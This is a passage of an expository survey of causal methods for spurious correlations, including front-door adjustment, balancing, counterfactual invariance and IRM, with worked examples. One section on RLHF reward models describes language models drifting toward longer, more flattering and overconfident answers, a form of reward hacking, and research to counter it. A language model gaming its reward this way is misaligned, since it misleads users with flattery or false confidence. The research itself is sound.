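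Averaging therefore contributes, but this doesn't prove that it removes confounding, because averaging over many random choices of patches also reduces the noise from relying on a single choice. The digit results are better evidence. Averaging lowered accuracy on familiar data from 97.4% to 82.9% but raised it on unfamiliar data, as one would expect if the network had stopped using a colour cue that worked in training.

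### Front-door adjustment with repainted images

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, object that collections of images rarely record the confounders that backdoor adjustment needs. They allow for hidden confounders that differ between environments, such as the texture of an art style, and for others that don't, such as the grey of elephants, which might lead a model to call a grey dog an elephant. They turn to the front-door formula, which uses a mediator M between the image and the label:

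P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Nguyen and colleagues choose the image's content as the mediator, meaning whatever in the image always predicts the label. The formula then requires the probability of label y given the content of image x combined with some other image x′. To estimate this, they repaint x in the style of x′ with a style-transfer program and run the classifier on the result. They average the predictions over three styles for each program and mix in the prediction for the original image.

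The front-door formula requires that the image influence the label only through the content, and that no hidden variable affect both the content and the label except through the image. Style transfer doesn't test either condition. It also fills the same gap in the records as before, because each image comes with only one content. The method assumes that a repainted elephant is still an elephant, which is reasonable for most changes of style but fails if the repainting is too strong. In one experiment, accuracy improved as the researchers strengthened the new style, then fell as the animals became hard to recognise.

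The main test used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The researchers trained on three of the four styles, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test style.

| Training | Use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 79.5% |
| Repainted images as extra examples | Ordinary | 84.8% |
| Front-door average | Ordinary | 84.9% |
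| Front-door average | Front-door average | 86.8% |

Most of the gain came from adding the repainted images. Using the front-door average in training added 0.1 points, and using it again at test time added 1.9. Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model with the extra images and average only at test time, so the results don't show whether the test-time gain depends on causal training. They also suggest that averaging might help because repainting an unfamiliar image puts it in a style the classifier already knows. That would raise accuracy even if nothing were confounded.

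The comparison with rival methods is also less clear than it appears in the table. On a set of digit images, the front-door method reached 81.3%. A causal method called CIRL reached 78.1% when the researchers ran its code themselves, but its published figure is 82.5%.

### Balancing the training examples

Another approach is to change the training data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, assume that the label and a hidden feature together produce the image, and that only the association between the two varies with the environment:

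Y → X ← X_s

In a balanced dataset, Y and X_s are independent and every label is equally common. Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for balanced data has the lowest worst-case loss over all the environments they consider, if those environments are diverse enough. They count the environments as diverse enough if, whenever the label and the hidden feature are associated in one environment, the best classifier for that environment does worse than guessing in some other environment. The coloured digits illustrate this kind of failure, since the colour rule is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% at test.

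The method builds such data by matching, a technique from the study of medical treatments, with the label treated as the treatment. For example, ten red images from the first training environment might include nine with label 1 and one with label 0. The method pairs each one with another red image that has the opposite label, which adds nine images with label 0 and one with label 1. The twenty images now include ten with each label, so red no longer predicts the label. A high digit still has label 1 with probability 0.75, because matching on colour does not change how the digit relates to the label.

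With many labels, the method can give each example partners from only some of the others. If there are m labels and each example has a partners, perfect matching changes the probability of label y among images with hidden feature x_s to

[a/(m − 1) + (m − 1 − a)/(m − 1) × P(y | x_s)] / (a + 1)

This is the original probability with no partners and 1/m with m − 1 partners. Using more partners removes more of the association but makes poor matches more likely.

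The method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compact description of the images, and uses differences between the training environments to infer the hidden feature. No one has to specify which feature is spurious. The proof that this is possible requires the number of labels times the number of environments to exceed the number of quantities that describe the hidden feature.

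On a version of the coloured digits with ten labels, balancing raised the test accuracy of ordinary training from 14.3% to 69.8%. This is close to the best a model can do from the digit's shape, because 25% of the labels were changed at random. Another method, which regroups the training data according to a first model's mistakes, did about as well, at 69.7%.

On the original version with two labels, balancing raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 10.0% to 37.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing and the 75% that following the digit would give. Combining balancing with CORAL, which makes the features' statistics similar across environments, gave the best result, 57.2%. The method may have recovered the hidden feature less well here because two labels and two environments give only four combinations from which to identify it, compared with twenty in the other version.

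### When the data contain no exceptions

Matching depends on finding a red image with the opposite label. If every red image has label 1, none exists, and the algorithm instead takes the closest image with that label, which has another colour. Weighting also fails, as it did for the camels that never stand on pasture.

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, tested how much a few exceptions to a spurious correlation help models that produce the sound for a video. The sound should depend on the event, such as a cup hitting the floor, and not on how the objects look. In their simplest simulation there are eight events and eight appearances. The "video" is a list of numbers that encodes the event weakly and the appearance strongly, so appearance is the easier cue. In training, each event is paired with its own appearance with probability ρ and with a random one otherwise.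 At test, appearance is always random.

When ρ = 1, a model that uses the appearance and one that uses the event make the same predictions on every training example. Xu and colleagues prove that the two models therefore have equal training losses, but different test losses whenever different events sound different. More data of the same kind cannot help. The table gives an ordinary model's mean squared error at test after different amounts of training.

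| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

When the correlation was perfect (ρ = 1), more training strengthened the model's reliance on the shortcut, but at 0.95 or below, more training removed it. At 0.99, where fewer than one example in a hundred broke the pattern, the reliance was almost gone by 6,000 steps. A larger model did not help when there were no exceptions to the pattern. At ρ = 1, increasing the number of parameters from 2,700 to 1.1 million left the test error at about 0.18.

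Overlap has to hold for each event separately. When Xu and colleagues made the correlation perfect for half of the events and gave the rest random appearances, the error was 0.0488 on the first half and 0.0012 on the second. A model can therefore learn a shortcut for classes that have no exceptions, even if the dataset contains plenty of exceptions overall.

Overlap is enough for ordinary training here because the event and the distance of its source determine the sound, apart from a little noise. Once the model can identify the event, appearance adds nothing, just as comments on taste add nothing to comments on appearance in the beer reviews. In the coloured digits, exceptions make up 10% or 20% of the training images, but the label is partly random given the digit, so colour keeps improving the predictions however long training lasts. The overlap makes it possible to adjust for colour,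 but isn't enough to make the model ignore it.

When appearance is perfectly correlated with the event (ρ = 1), the training data contain no exceptions, so they have to be created. Xu and colleagues changed an event's appearance, then either trained the model on the altered event with its original sound or penalised any change in the predicted sound. These methods reduced the test error from 0.183 to 0.0012 and 0.0011, respectively. As with the repainted images, both require knowing which feature is spurious and how to change it without changing the label. When the simulation contained four appearance features, each perfectly correlated with the event, varying three of them was no better than varying none, because the model used the fourth.

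Results on a real system were much harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues tested MMAudio, a model that generates sound for videos, on edited versions of 24 real clips. Turning a clip grey changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, but random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 60%, so the effect of removing colour may not reflect a shortcut based on colour.

They then trained the model further so that recolouring would affect its output less. On a separate set of clips, the share of greyed clips whose sound changed fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. The effects of random noise and of playing the clip backwards fell by similar amounts, even though reversing a clip alters the event itself and may well call for a different sound. The extra training seems to have made the model less sensitive to its input in general, so the improvement on greyed clips is not evidence that the training removed a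 particular shortcut.

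## How the choice of causal graph changes the remedy

Adjusting for a feature can correct an estimate or spoil it, depending on where the feature sits in the causal graph. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, compare two graphs that give opposite advice about the same feature. In both, an image X determines a causal feature X_c, such as the shape of a digit, and a spurious feature X_s, such as its colour, and X_c affects the label Y. In one graph, a hidden common cause U connects the colour to the label. In the other, the colour and the label share an effect, R:

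X_c ← X → X_s ← U → Y

X_c ← X → X_s → R ← Y

R is the representation that a network learns, and Qin and colleagues treat training as conditioning on it.

Each graph has a backdoor path from X_c to Y. In the common-cause graph, the colour is a collider on this path, so the path stays closed unless we condition on the colour. In the shared-effect graph, the collider is R, so conditioning on R opens the path and also conditioning on the colour closes it again. Adjusting for the colour is therefore a mistake in the common-cause graph, but necessary in the shared-effect graph once we condition on R.

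### One set of records, two answers

In the first training environment of the coloured digits, a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75. The figure is 0.964 if the image is red and 0.25 if it is green. Half of all images are red, so adjusting for the colour gives

0.964 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.607

These records fit the common-cause graph if U is the random event that flips a quarter of the labels, and the colouring rule uses the digit and the flip instead of the finished label. The unadjusted 0.75 is then correct for what would happen if someone made every digit high. But the same records could arise if the colour came first and influenced both which digit somebody drew and which label it received. The colour would then be a confounder, and 0.607 would be correct. We could not determine which of these happened by collecting more images.

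Qin and colleagues reject the common-cause graph because a network they trained failed to generalise. They trained it in the ordinary way on digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, and its accuracy fell sharply on images where colour and label were unrelated. Nothing confounds X_c and Y in the common-cause graph, so they expected the network to generalise if that graph were correct.

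That expectation is justified only for a model that uses X_c alone. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, and under the common-cause graph colour lowers it because it carries information about U. The records in the example are identical under both histories, so a network trained on them would fail in the same way under either. In the version that Qin and colleagues used, the digit must have determined most labels, since accuracy exceeded 95% when training and test data matched. Even then, a network may rely on colour if it is easier to learn than shape, as the appearance of objects was easier to learn in the experiments on sounds for videos.

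The shared-effect graph also has problems. In its full form, X_c has an arrow into R too, so conditioning on R opens the path X_c → R ← Y, and holding the colour fixed does not close it. Training probably does not condition on R at all, because a finished network computes R from the image without seeing the label, and nobody selects images by their representations.

An analyst who can't decide between two graphs may not have to choose. Qin and colleagues give an example in which a variable whose role is uncertain shares a measured common cause with the label. Adjusting for the uncertain variable is wrong under one of the graphs, but adjusting for the common cause is right under both.

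### Weighting by the propensity score

Qin and colleagues choose the shared-effect graph, so they adjust for X_s by inverse-probability weighting. They split each image into high frequencies (edges and fine detail), which they treat as X_c, and low frequencies (broad patches of light and colour), which they treat as X_s. They sort each component into clusters and weight every training example by 1/P(X_c | X_s). They also create extra examples by blending the low frequencies of one image into another.

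They added both steps to the balancing method that matches each image to similar images with different labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over every choice of test environment.

| Training | Coloured digits | Camera traps | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5 | 46.1 | 70.9 |
| Balancing | 60.1 | 48.0 | 72.3 |
| Balancing, weighting and blending | 62.5 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
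| Balancing with CORAL | 66.6 | 47.0 | 74.0 |
| Balancing with CORAL, weighting and blending | 67.8 | 48.3 | 74.8 |

The gains are small, and on the coloured digits the results varied between runs by about as much as the method improved them. Qin and colleagues also tested each step separately on five of the datasets. The averages of their figures are 67.3 for balancing alone, 67.4 with only the weights added, 67.0 with only the blended images added, and 68.5 with both, so the adjustment by itself contributed almost nothing.

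This is expected when the weights depend on the input but not the label, because such weights don't change the label's probability for any given input. A red high digit has label 1 with probability 0.964 before and after the weighting, and a network flexible enough to learn this will keep using the colour. Qin and colleagues count the improvement as further support for their graph, but combining reweighting with extra images could raise accuracy under either graph.

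### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues begin from the model's behaviour. Developers often test a model by changing a detail that should not matter, such as replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review, and checking that the prediction stays the same. Let Z be the attribute that should not matter. (Z stood for an adjustment set in earlier sections, but here it is a single attribute.) Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had been left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

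f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The definition applies to each input individually and doesn't mention environments. Checking it directly requires altered copies of the inputs, which are hard to produce when the attribute is as diffuse as a review's tone. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that they can observe in ordinary data.

They divide the input into three parts according to their causal relationships, without having to say which words belong to which part:

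- X₁, which Z does not affect;
- X₂, which Z affects and which also has a causal link to the label;
- X₃, which Z affects and which has no causal link to the label.

An invariant predictor can use only X₁. This implies different things for the data depending on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

In the earlier example of "helpful" votes for product reviews, Z is whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find helpful, and this detail belongs to X₂. In a second example, a model predicts the star rating that goes with a film review, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the text and prediction is anti-causal. If the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of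 other genres, his name belongs to X₂.

Text causes label: Z → X₂ → Y ← X₁

Label causes text: Z → X₂ ← Y → X₁

In both graphs, Z also affects X₃ and may have a further association with Y through a hidden common cause or selection into the data.

### Two structures, two conditions

Since an invariant prediction depends only on X₁, any independence between X₁ and Z must also hold between the prediction and Z. Veitch and colleagues derive these independences from the graphs in Theorem 3.2.

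| How the data arose | What an invariant prediction must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | Independent of Z given Y |
| Text causes label, and a hidden cause affects Z and Y | Independent of Z |
| Text causes label, selection depends on Z and Y, and the association is purely spurious | Independent of Z given Y |

When the label Y causes the text, a hidden common cause U creates the open path Z ← U → Y → X₁, and holding Y fixed closes it. When the text causes the label, the path is Z ← U → Y ← X₁. Y is a collider on this path, so the path is closed, and holding Y fixed would open it.

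Selection changes the remedy again. If inclusion in the data, S, depends on both Z and Y, selection opens the path X₁ → Y → S ← Z, and holding Y fixed closes it. But Y is also a collider between X₁ and X₂, so holding it fixed could open another path to Z. The theorem's assumption that the association is purely spurious rules this out, because it means that once we know X₁ and Z, the rest of the text adds no information about Y.

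Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, derive these conditions from a single rule. An invariant prediction must be independent of Z given any set of variables valid for estimating Z's effect on the model's prediction. The backdoor criterion finds such sets. The empty set is valid in the confounded helpful-vote data, and the star rating is valid in the film reviews.

The two conditions generally conflict. Suppose that 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings, and that a model recognises 90% of good ratings and 90% of bad ones in either genre. Its predictions are then independent of genre given the true rating. But it predicts a good rating for

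0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of romantic comedies

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of horror films

so its predictions are not independent of genre. To make these two shares equal, the model would have to make more mistakes about at least one genre. With two possible labels, a prediction can satisfy both conditions only if it is unrelated to the label or the label is unrelated to Z.

The same conflict arises in fairness research, where Z is an attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, and equalised odds requires them to be independent of it given the true outcome. According to Veitch and colleagues, how the data arose determines which of these criteria follows from treating individuals the same way.

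### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues train a model towards either condition by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z. The conditional penalty measures the same difference separately within each label. Both penalties require recorded values of Z or a proxy for it, but data from one environment are enough.

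The researchers first fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict the ratings of clothing reviews in which common words such as "the" had one of two meaningless endings. The ending matched the rating in 30% of the training reviews. Reviewers write their text to explain a rating, so the conditional penalty fits the graph. When they swapped the endings, the model trained with this penalty changed its predicted label for as few as 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and a marginal penalty strong enough to improve invariance reduced accuracy.

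They then used natural attributes, with the review's sentiment as Z. One task was to predict helpful votes, and another was to predict whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, which affects what people write about it. In training, the label matched the sentiment 30% of the time. When the match rose to 80% in testing, the model without a penalty did worse than guessing at predicting helpful votes. In each task, the penalty that fitted the graph gave the best accuracy across test sets, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. For product categories, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

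Another test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction". Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, often using words such as "not" for contradictions. The label therefore caused the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.

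### What invariance guarantees elsewhere

Theorem 4.2 covers environments that have the same causal graph and the same overall frequency of each label, but differ in the hidden common cause or the selection rule. Under its conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in each of these environments.

If the label causes the text, no further condition is needed. If the text causes the label and only selection is at work, the association must be purely spurious. A hidden common cause requires one more assumption, that it and X₁ have additive effects:

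Y = g(X₁) + h(U) + noise

The noise must average zero for every value of X₁. To see why additivity matters, suppose half of book reviews and half of clothing reviews are detailed (X₁ = 1). Among book reviews, 90% of the detailed ones and 30% of the others are helpful. Among clothing reviews, 60% are helpful whether or not they are detailed. The overall share of helpful reviews is then 60% for any mix of products, as the theorem requires.

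| Share of books | Detailed reviews that are helpful | Other reviews that are helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 36% |
| 20% | 66% | 54% |

How much detail raises the chance depends on the product, so a predictor that uses only X₁ gives the wrong probabilities when the mix of products changes. If detail raised the chance by the same amount for both products, changing the mix would not change this link.

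Even the invariant predictor with the lowest loss may do worse in every environment than a predictor that uses X₂. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the only feature is 1 when Y and Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A feature value of 1 then guarantees that Y is 1 in every environment. But because Z affects the feature, an invariant predictor must ignore the feature and make the same prediction for every input. Their Theorem 4.4 shows that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if the association is purely spurious and the data contain exceptions to it.

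### Independence without invariance

Invariance implies the independence conditions, but not the reverse. If a model's prediction behaved like the staircase light controlled by two switches, with Z as one switch and the other set at random to be up half the time, the prediction would be independent of Z. The marginal penalty would then be zero, even though flipping Z would change every prediction.

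Fawkes and Evans work through the general case with two values of Z and two possible predictions. Each input behaves in one of four ways as Z changes: the prediction is always 0, always 1, a copy of Z or the reverse of Z. If copying and reversing are equally common, they cancel in the data. If the model predicts 1 for half the inputs at each value of Z, the same data could arise with anywhere from 0% to 100% of predictions unchanged. If it predicts 1 for 80% at each value, at least 60% of predictions must be unchanged, but that bound comes from the imbalance between 1s and 0s. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence alone provides no bound.

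They also show that exact invariance is hard to achieve. In almost every causal model with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no descendant of Z. If Z affects every feature, an invariant predictor must almost always be constant. This is a serious worry for text, since an author's mood or a film's genre may affect every sentence.

The result is about perfect invariance, which a model can approach without reaching. Because Veitch and colleagues altered the reviews and counted the labels that changed, their figure of 1.4% is good evidence for the conditional penalty. A small penalty value would not have shown the same thing.

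### Length and flattery in reward models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. If people tend to favour longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to give those answers higher scores, and further training will make the language model's responses longer and more flattering.

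In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models, where Z is length, flattery or a demographic attribute. Their graph includes an arrow from Z directly to the annotator's choice, so length is a real cause of the recorded preference. It is spurious only if the intended label is response quality. They derive the marginal condition from this graph, which is that rewards should be independent of Z. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the preferred and rejected responses.

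| Test | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 responses contain the flattering phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews that mention the biased topic | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy on IMDB reviews that mention the biased topic | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

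The accuracy rows are averages over three topics. Neither penalty is always best, and on film reviews the conditional penalty did much worse than ordinary training.

The conditional penalty may have won on the flattery data because of how the researchers built it. In pairs where one response was already labeled as better, they added "Yes, you are right." to the better response 80% of the time and to the worse one otherwise, so the placement of the phrase depended on the label. Since 80% of the responses with the phrase were better, a reward model that judged quality perfectly would score them higher on average. The marginal penalty would penalize this difference, but the conditional penalty would not. The result also doesn't show whether a model would agree with a user who was wrong, because the user's suggested answer in the prompt template is correct.

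*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal parts of the reward model's representation. It reports that preferred mathematical answers receive almost the same average reward at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups. By Fawkes and Evans's argument, the averages could be equal even if the reward rises with length for some questions and falls for others.

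These methods penalise a factor that someone has named. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to list what makes an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. Its graph assumes that true quality depends only on the question and these attributes. It also assumes that this dependence would be the same with different annotators, who thus take the role of environments in the invariance argument.

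Crome, a method for training reward models, has a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse on one attribute, and trains the reward model to score the better version higher. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answer is relevant any longer and a difference in reward must come from something like length or style. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2%. It depends on the language model to list the right attributes and to change one without changing much else. A language model that treats length as thoroughness could build the same error into the new examples.

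### When the language model changes the data

A reward model faces a difficulty that a review classifier does not, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, and these can differ from the responses on which anyone checked the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

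Bias substitution occurs when penalizing one spurious feature shifts a model toward another. Length and confidence are both correlated with high rewards, so a model penalized only for length can still get high rewards through confidence. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated videos when one spurious feature remained.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a method removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it, even if the score uses the true quality of those responses. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone. They recommend testing on the responses that optimisation produces, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery together.

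*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats five types of bias together by intervening on selected neurons of a reward model. It chooses how many neurons to change for each type from 16,807 combinations. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, even a joint correction needs to be tested on the responses it leads a language model to write.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the idea to the language model itself. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's sex or race, so they did not have to infer invariance from independence. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, because some questions, including medical ones, call for different answers. No dataset can settle which label is right, and Demir and colleagues call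 their own choices contestable.

The starting model was fine-tuned on conversations that mention no people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. The reward model contributed to this, since it scored identical responses differently when only the demographic wording of the prompt changed. The most successful method tested therefore rewords the answer written for a man to refer to a woman, then scores it and the answer written for a woman under the same prompt. Training pushes the average scores of the two sets of answers together.

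Three other language models judged this method's open-ended responses to be the most consistent between groups. An alternative that matched the model's word-by-word probabilities did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where short demographic remarks appeared and the two responses diverged. All the methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it.

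## Finding stable features when the graph is unknown

When the causal graph is unknown, an analyst with data from several environments can use invariance to rule out candidate sets of causes. If the label is independent of the environment given its causes, then any set of features that leaves the label dependent on the environment can't be the complete set of causes.

### Testing every subset

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction:

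1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the label has the same relation to those features in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

Take the two districts with different smoking rates, and let the candidate features be smoking and the blood test.

| Features in the subset | Group compared | Disease in A | Disease in B | Result |
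|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 10% | 15% | rejected |
| Blood test | People who test positive | 50% | 61% | rejected |
| Smoking | Smokers | 30% | 30% | kept |
| Smoking and blood test | Smokers who test positive | 79% | 79% | kept |

Smoking is the only feature in both kept subsets, so the procedure returns smoking. Taking the intersection removes the blood test, which is stable together with smoking but doesn't cause the disease.

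For linear models, one version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, which rules out the empty set of predictors. Once they condition on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. The procedure therefore returns YPL273W unless some other set that excludes it also passes, in which case it returns nothing.

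Let S* be the true set of causes and Ŝ the reported set. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

S* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and if it passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, but the analyst doesn't need to correct for that many tests, because the intersection can include a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects S*.

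The guarantee limits false discoveries, but the procedure can still miss true causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes automatically, so the procedure reports nothing. It can also report nothing when two features duplicate each other. For example, if the records include a blood nicotine measurement that tracks smoking perfectly, smoking and nicotine each pass alone, and the two subsets have no feature in common. Adding an environment can only increase the number of causes the data could in principle identify, but splitting a fixed number of records into more environments weakens each test.

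An analyst doesn't have to know what changed between environments, but must assume that the change didn't act on the label directly and that the random part of the label has the same distribution in every environment. The numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues breaks the second assumption, because the noise in the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing the label on its cause then leaves errors with different variances, so with enough data the procedure rejects every set of features, including the true one.

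### Learning the variables as well

Peters and colleagues assume that the candidate causes are columns in a table. For a photograph, the columns would be pixels, but Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the things photographed, not between pixels. Text has the same problem, since no single word in a review is the reviewer's opinion.

Each image of a coloured digit has 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, or 392 numbers, which gives about 10¹¹⁸ subsets to test. The search would fail even with unlimited computing power, because each number depends on both the shape and the colour. For example, a red digit appears in the red channel and leaves the green one blank. Adding the two channels gives a grey image that keeps the shape and loses the colour, but no subset of the original numbers does this.

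Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, therefore learns a representation Φ of the input along with a classifier w that turns Φ into a prediction. The objective is to minimise

Σ R_e(w∘Φ)

over Φ and w, where the sum runs over the training environments and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The condition is that, in each environment taken separately, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. A representation that reveals colour fails this condition, because red means label 1 with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so the best classifiers differ.

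This is a two-level problem. Merely checking the condition for one candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment, and the search has to consider a great many candidates. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler objective in practice:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. The penalty is zero if this scaling wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

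Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the coloured digits to a version that is easy to check by hand. The inputs are just the digit class and the colour, each coded as −1 or +1 like the label, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose a predictor returns c times the colour. Its derivative is

c² − c(1 − 2m)

where m is the share of images whose colour mismatches the label. This is zero at c = 0.8 in the environment with 10% mismatches and at c = 0.6 in the one with 20%, so no value except c = 0 works in both. For a predictor that returns c times the digit, c = 0.5 works in both, because the digit mismatches the label 25% of the time in each.

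The penalty weight λ must be large to change which predictor has the lower total. A colour predictor with c = 0.7 has losses of 0.185 and 0.325 in the two environments, a total of 0.51, while the digit predictor's total is 0.75. The colour predictor's squared derivatives add up to about 0.01, so λ must reach about 25 before the digit predictor has the lower penalised total.

On the real images, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ordinary training. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose their model by trying many random settings and keeping the one with the highest minimum accuracy over all the environments, including the test environment.

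Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared error as the loss. IRM still had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But when they picked the IRM run that best met its training objective, as someone without access to the test environment might, that run had a notably worse test loss than a predictor that always returns zero.

### A zero penalty without invariance

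The practical penalty checks only the overall scale of the predictions, and a predictor can get the scale right without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues found an example by changing the mismatch rates in their two-input version. The digit mismatches the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour mismatches the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% at test.

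| | Ordinary training | Truly invariant predictor | Best predictor with zero penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when digit and colour are both +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when digit is +1 and colour is −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in training environment 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in training environment 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last column relies on colour more than the ordinary one does, but its penalty is exactly zero. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when the digit and the colour are both +1 and 0.385 when only the digit is. Compared with these averages, the predictor is slightly overconfident when the two features agree and very underconfident when they disagree. The penalty is zero because these errors cancel when the derivative adds them up. They also cancel in the second training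 environment, where the averages are 0.929 and 0.5.

All three predictors follow the digit when giving a yes-or-no answer, so they are equally accurate in every environment. But the confidence of their predictions suffers.

Kamath and colleagues show that the choice stays the same after adding any number of environments where the colour mismatches the label less than 28% of the time. Raising λ makes the result worse, because it moves the solution from the ordinary predictor towards the one in the last column. When they trained neural networks on images with these mismatch rates, IRM lost its advantage over ordinary training. The two had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRM would do worse with perfect optimisation.

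Sampling error is a separate problem. In another example, the digit mismatches the label 25% of the time, and the colour mismatches it 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three environments. The exact version of the penalty then selects the digit predictor. But when Kamath and colleagues shifted the rates by at most half a percentage point, the only predictor left with zero penalty was the one that always returns zero. A shift of that size would be expected by chance in a sample of about 7,500 images. So λ has to be large enough to discourage the shortcut, but not so large that the model stops predicting anything, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

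Even a truly invariant predictor isn't always the best one. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss ranges from 0.455 to 0.50. If the training environments are all ones where the second predictor's loss is near 0.455, IRM picks that predictor, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

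### How many environments are enough

A combination of spurious features can also look stable only because there are too few environments. Suppose photographs of cows and camels have two background features, greenness and brightness. Within each species, the two features are independent and each has variance 1.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average greenness for cows | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
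| Average brightness for cows | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
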